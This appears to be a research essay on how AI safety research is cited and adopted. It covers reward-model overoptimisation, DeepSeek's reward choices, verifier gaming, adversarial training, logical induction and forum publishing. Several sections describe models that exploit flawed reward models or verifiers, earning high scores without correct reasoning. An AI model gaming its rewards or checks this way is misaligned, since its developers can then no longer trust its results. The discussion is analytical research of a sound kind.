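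The main weakness is that the gold standard is itself a model. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the proxy ranked the correct answer, "A sponge", highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top-ranked response was a rambling answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Scores on single questions are noisier than the averages behind the formulas, but the experiment could not measure a gap between the gold model and human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

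Later researchers have used the formulas as well as citing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve based on the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve based on d, the form the best-of-n formula takes, did about as well. The result therefore supports the general pattern of rise and fall more than the particular formula for reinforcement learning.

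*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the work of Gao and colleagues its closest empirical predecessor. It examines how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data, a question they had left open.

Gao and colleagues wrote about reward hacking six years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and did not cite it, although Schulman co-wrote both papers. They cited newer collections of examples and theoretical work instead. In this case, at least, the omission cannot be explained by the later team not knowing about the earlier agenda.

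### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, explains DeepSeek's choice of rewards in unusual detail. For mathematics, programming and logic problems, DeepSeek used simple rules, with a program that compared the model's final answer with the known answer or ran its code on test cases. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for these problems because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. The report cites no source for this observation.

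DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, because helpfulness can't be checked with rules, but it used them sparingly. The last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward model's score rose while the language model's results on programming contests fell. Gao and colleagues had described the same pattern, using a gold model where DeepSeek used a programming test. DeepSeek defines reward hacking in this part of its report without citing anyone for it.

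DeepSeek abandoned an approach that used a reward model to score each step of a solution. It writes that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and cites Gao and colleagues in support. But Gao and colleagues studied reward models that score whole responses, and showed that larger ones withstand optimisation for longer, so their work only loosely supports such a strong claim.

Reward hacking thus shaped how DeepSeek trained its model, but DeepSeek cites a safety paper on the problem only once, for a less important decision. A citation count would therefore miss reward hacking's influence on the more important ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers DeepSeek's work, explains that the company avoided learned reward models to prevent reward hacking, but cites no safety paper there. A reader who learns the practice from the survey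 would naturally cite DeepSeek rather than safety research.

One company's report can't show how common this is among developers, and DeepSeek may be unusual in explaining its choice of rewards at all.

### Who gets the credit now

As training on checkable answers has spread, researchers have begun publishing work on how models exploit verifiers, the programs that check the answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines tasks in which a model has to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, and looks for models that satisfy the verifier without finding such a rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses when a verifier's mistakes make training go wrong.

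The next table lists the sources that each work in a small, hand-picked sample cites when it introduces the general idea of reward hacking. A work may cite other sources elsewhere.

| Work | Year | Cited for the general idea of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Examples collected by Krakovna and colleagues (2020) and Lehman and colleagues (2020) |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | None |
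| *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* | 2026 | Krakovna and colleagues (2020) |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | 2026 | Skalse and colleagues (2022) |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 2026 | Wiener (1960), Leike and colleagues (2017) |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | 2026 | Amodei and colleagues (2016) and six later works |

Research papers about reward hacking still credit safety research for the idea, but they mostly cite newer work, such as a collection of examples from DeepMind or a formal definition. Only one of the six papers cites the 2016 agenda where it introduces the idea. It is ordinary in science for newer sources to replace older ones in citations, and this is not quite the same as absorption. In this sample, only the engineers' report introduces the idea without citing a source.

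The term "reward hacking" has spread more widely than the proposed remedies. DeepSeek's main defence was to use simple rules wherever an answer could be checked. The nearest item on the 2016 list is "careful engineering", an idea that developers had little need to get from a safety paper. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of a model's responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training. That resembles a suggestion in the agenda's discussion of oversight, to combine a few reliable evaluations that take a lot of effort with many that take little. But the idea may have arisen independently, since spot checks are an obvious response to an unreliable test.

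Simple rules have not ended the problem either. A program that checks only the final answer can't detect whether the stated reasoning is what led to it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested such a verifier and found that it did no better than chance at preferring faithful explanations to unfaithful ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using another model to grade the answers against a list of criteria. Even with the stronger of two graders, a panel of reference models rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met during training. DeepSeek says that tasks such as writing, where no rule can determine what is good, remain an open challenge for large-scale reinforcement learning.

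### Whether engineers needed the safety papers

Engineers may have discovered reward hacking on their own. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about machines pursuing badly chosen goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 research agenda, noted that game-playing programs were already exploiting bugs to win, and that such problems could create a good deal of extra work for developers. A developer whose model fails after weeks of training has good reason to find out why, even if no paper has described the problem.

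*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes such an encounter. The team trained a model on mathematics problems, using a small language model as the verifier. The verifier had done well on a fixed set of test answers, but after about 450 rounds of training its scores had diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, which the team used as a more reliable judge. The trained model's accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed. A rule-based verifier did not have this problem. Anyone who saw these results would probably reach DeepSeek's conclusion.

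But the team could see the problem early only because it was already comparing two scores. Reward hacking looks like success when the training reward is the only measure. Somebody has to suspect that the reward is wrong before getting a second score at every stage, and a well-known name for the failure makes that suspicion more likely. RLHF also included a precaution, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and companies that copied the method copied the penalty too.

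There is moderately good evidence that DeepSeek absorbed the idea from safety research. The company uses the field's term, defines it much as safety researchers do, and cites a safety paper by Gao and colleagues. That doesn't show that the paper changed any decision. DeepSeek says its choice of rules came from its own observation, and it gives a second reason unrelated to safety research. Learned reward models need retraining as the policy improves, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process, so DeepSeek would have had grounds to prefer rules for mathematics and code even without any research on reward hacking.

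## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues slightly altered photographs of a school bus and a white dog, and their image classifier labeled both as ostriches. Other researchers later put small stickers on a stop sign, which caused a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

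There are thousands of papers on adversarial examples, including some of the most cited in safety research, but interviews with organisations that use machine learning suggest that few of these organisations did anything about the problem. DeepSeek, by contrast, acted on reward hacking but rarely cited safety papers about it.

### How adversarial training works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such examples mainly because they behave largely linearly, adding up many small contributions. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and a faint change to any one of them moves the model's score by 0.001. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If they all move the score in the same direction, it moves by 10, which could be enough to change the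 model's label from "dog" to "ostrich".

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered pictures as well as, or instead of, the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a minimisation over the worst nearby input:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε ]

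Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change to the picture is δ, and ε is the largest change allowed. Training alternates between searching for the altered picture with the highest loss under the current weights (the inner part) and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that picture (the outer part).

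For example, suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 3.0 on the worst altered version within the limit, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. A is better under the ordinary training objective, which uses the loss on the original picture, but B is better under the adversarial objective, which uses the worst-case loss. In practice, the search for the worst version is approximate, so a model can do well on the altered pictures found in training and still fail on others.

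### How much the research is cited

According to Toner and Acharya, the 2014 and 2015 papers were the two most cited in CSET's robustness clusters, and the 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022. ICLR (2024) named the 2014 paper a runner-up for its Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2018 Paper* (2026) ranks the paper by Mądry and colleagues second among papers from the 2018 conference.

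Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list using a program trained on Carlini's entries, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. However, the program also picks up work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its rules) and poisoned training data, so not all of the added papers are about adversarial examples in the original sense.

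A field this large can produce very high citation counts without any outside readers. CSET found 6,154 papers in its robustness clusters, about the same as the number of citations to the 2015 paper. Probably not all of them cited it, but the citation count alone can't show that any papers outside the field did.

Adversarial robustness is no longer the largest safety subject at the main machine-learning conferences. It accounts for 298 of their safety papers from 2019 to 2026, or 13%. The number of papers on it grew, but its share fell because other safety research grew faster. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 came later.

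### What organisations do about it

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

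Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three government bodies did not give a satisfactory answer about whether they secured their systems, and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the organisation's main worries were malware and fraudulent emails, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

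Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, the subject that dominated the research, and none chose physical ones such as the altered stop sign. The answers add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to pick one.

The sample was small and mostly from the United States and Europe, and it left out start-ups. But it over-represented organisations with good reason to care about security, so interest was probably lower elsewhere. The finding has also been widely repeated. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasts more than 2,300 papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they could not protect their models. This is very probably the same survey, so it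 shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Ignorance only partly explains why security staff gave defences against adversarial examples low priority. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that they also did so because real attackers use simpler methods. A gradient shows how the model's error would change with each small change to the input. Many attacks in the literature depend on it, but an outsider normally can't compute it for a company's private model.

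Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at security or technology companies, support this with three cases. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones, which did not necessarily use machine learning, could block most attacks. A commercial detector of phishing pages failed on simple, decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 attempts but was the last to submit its solutions, so counting attempts alone would understate its effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of attackers using gradients, though they admit that such use would be very hard to prove or rule out.

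"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is a position paper whose authors chose its cases, and later papers often repeat its conclusion without adding evidence. For instance, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it when arguing that defences against gradient attacks require a lot of resources and achieve little in systems that detect network intrusions. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) gathered broader evidence for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 practitioners, and their findings were more moderate than the position paper's title. They found that all six of the most-studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed the attacker knew more than an outsider usually would.

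Newer evidence on awareness is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This contrast is weak because the sample was so small and the result for work experience in machine learning (p = 0.056) narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The contrast is still consistent with earlier studies that Kakkad and colleagues review, including one of 72 practitioners that found awareness was low because functionality took priority.

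The advice has changed more clearly since 2020. Siva Kumar and colleagues treated the lack of defences as a gap to fill. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies are right not to build robust models (models that attackers can't easily fool), and should redesign the system around the model instead. Meanwhile, researchers have turned towards language models. Waseda's list for August 2026 includes many papers on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These attacks often require only ordinary writing, so the objection about gradients applies much less to them.

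### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered their larger network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, more than doubling the errors. It raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but the network still misclassified more than half of the altered pictures.

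Raff and colleagues adopt the common explanation that ordinary models pick up many faint statistical patterns that help them predict but that an attacker can easily disturb. A robust model has to ignore these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provided.

Raff and colleagues work out when the trade is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then break even when:

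z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well, a loss of at most 0.95 points. The loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.9 points. By this formula, adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if at least 8.3% of inputs were attacks, and the threshold rises to about 15% when the robust model's 45.8% accuracy under attack is included. Few businesses face attack rates close to that.

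The result depends heavily on assuming that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank can often recover money from an honest borrower it should have turned down, but not from a criminal who has moved the loan abroad. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 15% threshold falls to about 0.17%, or one input in 580, and a fraud detector could easily face a higher rate of attacks than that.

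The extra computation adversarial training requires is another deterrent, though probably a smaller one than Raff and colleagues suggest. Citing Mądry and colleagues, they say it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. But each step of the inner search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which implies a total of roughly eight times as much. That is still a large increase for a less accurate model.

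### Gains for capability research

Some capability researchers found a way to use adversarial examples as extra training data without losing accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues suggested that the loss arises because altered and unaltered pictures have different statistics, and training on both produces a compromise between them. These networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. The team kept separate averages for the two kinds of picture, and used only those for unaltered pictures after training.

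With this method, a leading image classifier gained 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet, the field's main test of image recognition. It gained more on harder tests: 6.5 points on pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, 7.0 on photographs chosen because models get them wrong, and 4.8 on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings. A bigger version scored 85.5% on ImageNet, slightly higher than a model with over nine times as many parameters that had also trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

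Language researchers reported smaller gains. In *FreeLB* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues made small changes to the numbers that represent words while fine-tuning language models. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for one model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for a stronger one.

Adversarial training can also help with transfer, in which developers train a model on one large dataset and then adapt it to another task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust models often did better after adaptation than ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. Mądry, who developed the defence, was a co-author.

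Capability researchers used the method in each of these cases, so each would count as a method citation. But they used it to improve accuracy, and Xie and colleagues did not intend their final model to withstand a determined attacker. Adversarial training also doesn't seem to have become a routine stage of building models the way RLHF did. A gain of 0.7 points is useful, but developers could often get more from extra data or a larger network.

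### Whether it counts as safety research

Some people don't count this literature as safety research. One reason is that it concerns attackers, while much safety research concerns systems that go wrong without one. Siva Kumar and colleagues made this distinction from a security perspective, excluding reward hacking and unfamiliar conditions from their interviews because no attacker causes them. Another reason is that an invisible change to a photograph of a dog seems only distantly related to the dangers of very capable AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which describes the conference classification, acknowledges that the classification does not score relevance to extreme risks and can include narrow topics. Toner and Acharya also wonder whether the prestige of adversarial examples drew researchers away from related problems.

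But there is a good argument for including it. The responses that a reward model scores far too highly during RLHF are much like adversarial examples, except that the training process, not an attacker, finds them. Jailbreaks are an even more direct link, since they defeat the safeguards on models in use.

The size of the AI safety field depends heavily on whether work on adversarial examples is counted. One cluster, almost entirely on this topic, held 4,406 of the 15,197 papers in CSET's safety clusters, so leaving it out would shrink the total by 29%.

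Including adversarial examples probably matters less for average citations. In ETO's data for 2017–2022, safety articles averaged 33 citations, against 16 for AI as a whole. The sample has about 30,000 safety articles and excludes the two founding papers, which are too old. If about 4,400 of the articles are on adversarial examples, those would have to average 132 citations for the rest to average 16. If 8,000 are, they would have to average 80. Both averages are possible in a field with such famous papers, but they are high for thousands of articles. Removing adversarial examples would therefore probably reduce safety's lead without eliminating it.

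## Agent foundations and research posted on forums

Agent foundations is mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Its researchers hope that a precise theory of such agents would help them predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Unlike research on adversarial examples, the field doesn't have thousands of papers or any very high citation counts, and it is probably the safety research that capability researchers cite least.

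*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 2,328 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. Only 27 of them (1.2%) are on agent foundations, which is about one in every 2,000 of all accepted papers.

Much of the work in agent foundations appears on internet forums, so capability researchers may never see it. But the work is also very abstract, so they might have ignored it wherever it appeared.

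### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, contains one of the best-known results in the field. The paper addresses a gap in probability theory, which explains how to handle uncertainty about a coin toss nobody has seen but has no good way to do so for a calculation nobody has finished, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

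The difficulty follows from a basic rule. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

Suppose the digit is a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies any true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything, which no person or computer can do.

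Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30% today, traders can buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another, which reveals what some of the shares are worth.

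Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader who sells one share for each digit receives 30 cents every time and owes $1 for about one digit in ten. The trader makes an average of 20 cents a share, or about $200 after 1,000 digits, and the total keeps growing. The trader can limit the risk by waiting for earlier shares to settle before selling more. The reasoner can stop these losses only by moving the price towards 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability of 10% for a digit it can't yet calculate.

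The logical induction criterion extends this to all statements and to a very large class of traders, those whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time. This means that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, a reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The paper also provides an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm works through a list of possible trading strategies, gives each a budget and combines them into a single trader. Every day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

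Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the beliefs of such a reasoner become logically consistent in the limit. The reasoner also learns many mathematical patterns well before it can prove them, and it develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. But they admit that the algorithm uses computation inefficiently and does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Most of the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

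### Who took up logical induction

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists noticed the paper quickly, in blog posts and a talk that would not add to its citation count. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced it on 12 September. A week later Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced it on a blog for mathematicians. Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, told readers of his blog on theoretical computer science that it addressed a question they had often raised. In November Critch (2016), one of the paper's authors, presented the result to a university seminar on logic and computation.

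Formal citations seem to be much scarcer. SciSpace, an index of research papers, lists five papers by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, with 21 citations in total. He co-wrote the logical induction paper, so if SciSpace has linked it to him correctly, it has at most 21 citations there. The index's figures for MIRI stop at 2020 and are probably incomplete, so a current count elsewhere would very likely be higher. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in the same year as the logical induction paper, has more than 3,600 on Google Scholar.

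Some of the interest in logical induction has come from people close to the original work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, discusses logical inductors as a model of reasoning with limited resources.

*ARCHES* also notes that the theory doesn't establish an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve, or usefully estimate how much computation a task will need. Capability researchers would have good reason to want both. Critch and Krueger add that a working theory of this kind would make some machine-learning experiments unnecessary, because researchers could predict the results.

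Another gap is that a logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't act on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) considers agents that face a long series of decisions, with various hypotheses that recommend choices and predict the rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing every hypothesis in some class and follow the ones whose predicted rewards arrive. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard, and the paper analyses what happens when two such agents play a game against each other. The paper extends the theory but doesn't provide a method for training AI systems.

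None of these works shows a capability researcher using logical induction, and the way it was published does little to explain why. The paper was freely available on a preprint server, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in the proceedings of an academic conference. The long version traces the problem through decades of philosophy and statistics, back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Someone training language models could have found and understood the paper and still had no use for an algorithm that its authors considered impractical.

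### Where the field publishes

Many other results in agent foundations never became papers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site that opened in 2018, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used a program to sort the articles into five clusters based on their titles and abstracts. The largest cluster, named "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, about a third of the total. The exact share is uncertain because the five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 in the two collections. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum, while applied work on training agents and language models appeared mostly on arXiv.

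The ratio of three posts to one paper probably exaggerates the Forum's share. Kirchner and colleagues collected every post on the Forum except event notices, but they assembled the arXiv papers from bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. When they later ran a classifier on one section of arXiv, it labeled 4,621 more papers as relevant. The classifier was far from perfect, so some of these probably weren't alignment research, but the original set of 707 papers clearly left out a great deal. A post is also often a smaller piece of work than a paper.

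The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster had 444 articles between them, or up to 45% of the total (less if they wrote some together). With so few people writing, a field can have lively discussions and still produce few citations.

In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the researchers who responded said the Forum was their main platform for sharing research. Newer figures are scarce, but the 2026 conference classification suggests classifying forum posts as well.

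Theorists now seem to have some reasons to write for other readers. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, expects fellows on its theory track to produce papers, reports or formal results. It lists the intended audiences as the agent foundations and alignment theory communities, alignment-related teams at leading AI companies, and academic venues for formal work, but does not mention capability researchers.

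### Indexing and review

Citation databases often omit forum posts, and posts are hard to count even for people who try. Riedel and Deibel built a database of safety research in 2020, with 125 web items from 2019 and 161 from 2020. They left all of these out of their main analysis because their coverage of posts was "much too haphazard". A little-known paper could enter the database more easily than a little-known post, because anything good enough for arXiv met their standard of quality, while a post had to be already notable within the community.

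Posts also lack some information that indexing software relies on. Many have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first few paragraphs instead. Some Forum users couldn't list a co-author until 2019, so older records may credit one person for joint work.

The people who built the Forum considered it an alternative to a journal, arguing that online discussion allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review. Riedel and Deibel illustrate how slow formal publication can be with "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares that was available by 2017 but not formally published until 2020.

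The quality of forum review is more doubtful. *An Alignment Journal* sets out a plan for a peer-reviewed journal for foundational alignment research, which its founders think existing venues serve badly. In a follow-up with the same main title, they describe feedback on forums and preprints as extremely uneven. A few pieces get close scrutiny, but all except the most popular often lack deep expert review. Experts get little reward for such reviewing because universities don't count it as professional work.

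The founders have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but one of them knows the literature unusually well. According to *The Alignment Journal*, Riedel is one of two managing editors leading the project, and there will be eight senior editors at launch. The journal plans to pay reviewers, attribute reviews to them and have them write a summary of each paper. It has begun inviting submissions, so it is too early to tell whether formal review attracts readers from outside the field.

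### Research kept private

Some research has no outside readers because the researchers never released it. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It was concerned that some findings could help others build more capable AI. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first worrying whether they were safe to share.

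SciSpace lists seven MIRI papers for 2015, seven for 2016 and five for 2017, but only one for 2018 and one for 2020. The drop looks like an effect of the policy, although MIRI announced it only late in 2018. SciSpace would show the same decline if MIRI's researchers had started writing posts instead of papers. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, and by 2022 Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, each had more than 90 articles in Kirchner and colleagues' foundations cluster. Riedel and Deibel warn that MIRI works in an unconventional way, and that people should be particularly careful when using their data to judge its impact.

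Citation counts don't measure the value of unreleased work. But at the end of 2020, MIRI reported less progress than it had hoped for in its newer research, so there may have been few results for capability researchers to use.

### The argument over writing for academics

Krueger, in *Publish or perish* (2023), argued that safety researchers outside universities and large AI companies should write up their work properly and try to publish it at machine-learning venues. He based the piece on conversations with several of them, who said that writing papers was a lot of work and that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger answered that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Machine-learning researchers were also becoming more interested in safety, so more of them might now read such work.

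The researchers then said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that nobody had the time or motivation to learn. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should perhaps require work that other people could read.

Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that staying out of academic venues protects a researcher from competition. Newcomers would have to come to that researcher for guidance, and more experienced people would be less likely to outdo the work. Commenters found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One pointed out that posting an idea without publishing it formally makes it easier for others to take the credit. That commenter thought it more likely that researchers had judged the drawbacks of academic publishing correctly, or had exaggerated them because formatting papers is boring. Krueger replied that he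 was describing what researchers' incentives encouraged, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

A more substantial objection was that conference papers take too much time. A commenter who works on alignment and neuroscience estimated that getting results into a machine-learning conference could halve the research some people get done, or worse if it affected which projects they chose. The commenter thought a post without specialist jargon would take far less time and have a similar chance of reaching machine-learning researchers. Many conference papers have few readers anyway. Neuroscientists the commenter contacted about their papers sometimes replied that nobody else had read them closely except collaborators and referees.

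Another commenter replied that this calculation left out most of the benefit, because publication mainly helps other people. Researchers who weigh only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. Peer review can also reveal that a supposed advance repeats existing work. The neuroscience commenter emailed scientists to ask for feedback, which most people who write on forums don't do.

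Several commenters described how outsiders reacted to forum research. One had shown posts to people in machine learning, who assumed that an unknown author must be unknown for a reason, or complained that they couldn't judge claims with so little connection to code or mathematics. A researcher in mainstream machine learning found posts on LessWrong, a larger forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum, even harder to understand than academic papers. These are anecdotes from people who chose to join the discussion, but they suggest that some outsiders find the posts and then give up on them, so making the posts easier to find wouldn't help them much.

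Both sides saw some merit in the compromise of putting a paper on arXiv and skipping the conference. Some commenters believed that arXiv's moderators did not want forum posts, while others pointed to alignment papers that the moderators had accepted despite imperfect formatting. One commenter, who had turned two pieces of work into preprints, including one on MIRI's approach to designing reliable agents, said that both needed major rewriting but that the effort was clearly worthwhile.

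Nobody in the discussion had compared the readership of similar work published as forum posts and as conference papers. Low readership for conference papers supports posting instead only if posts do at least as well with the same audience. Krueger gave no example of a theory that capability researchers adopted after its authors rewrote it as a paper. Some agent foundations work, such as a proof about ideal reasoning, may also suit a logic or philosophy conference much better than a machine-learning one, and few capability researchers would see it there.

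### Missing citations in the other direction

Safety authors have also been accused of ignoring relevant academic work. One critic compared four alignment topics with the academic literature and found that safety preprints often failed to mention closely related research that used different terms. For example, the preprint that proposed debate as a safety method did not mention about two decades of research on formal dialogue games, in which software agents exchange arguments under fixed rules. Work on aligning AI with human values overlaps with computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks rarely discusses formal verification, the use of logic to prove that a program or network stays within set limits.

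The critic did not accuse every author, since the main safety preprint on cooperation between AI systems had reviewed the academic literature well. The comparison left out agent foundations as too broad and vague to cover.

One reader objected that some of these expectations were like requiring a paper on human psychology to cite research on mice. The reader argued that a study of deep neural networks does not need to discuss how to interpret decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, and doubted that many papers on learning human values would gain from a comparison with older formal theories of preference. The critic answered that authors need not cite everything related to their subject, but should search for closely related work and then mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or use it and show where it fails.

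It seems reasonable to expect safety research to cite related academic work, and this can affect who uses the research, because academics often discover new work when it cites their own. A specialist in dialogue games is less likely to come across a safety paper on debate if it cites nobody in that field. But citing more academic work wouldn't necessarily attract capability researchers. *Logical Induction* discusses its predecessors at length, and most of them were philosophers, logicians and statisticians.

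### The logit lens

At least one technique from a forum post has entered the academic literature. In August 2020, a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, posted on LessWrong about a way of looking inside GPT-2 called the logit lens.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Higher scores mean higher probabilities for the next token. The logit lens carries out this conversion early, on the numbers from a middle layer:

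scores = W × norm(h)

Here h is the list of numbers after the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling the model normally applies at the end, and W is the model's own table for turning the result into scores. The output shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France is". After layer 10, "the" might score 3 and "Paris" 2, making "the" about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris" (e¹). After layer 20, "the" might still score 3 but "Paris" 6, making "Paris" about 20 times as probable as "the" (e³). A researcher could conclude that the answer emerged between those layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that plausible guesses often appeared in the middle layers and that later layers refined them.

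Academic researchers have since used the method and cited the post. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the "tuned lens", which adds a small trained correction for each layer because the original worked poorly on some models. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to study how the Llama 2 models handle different languages, and found that the middle layers often favoured English words even when neither the prompt nor the correct answer was in English. Both papers would count as method citations, and both groups built on a pseudonymous post that had no formal peer review.

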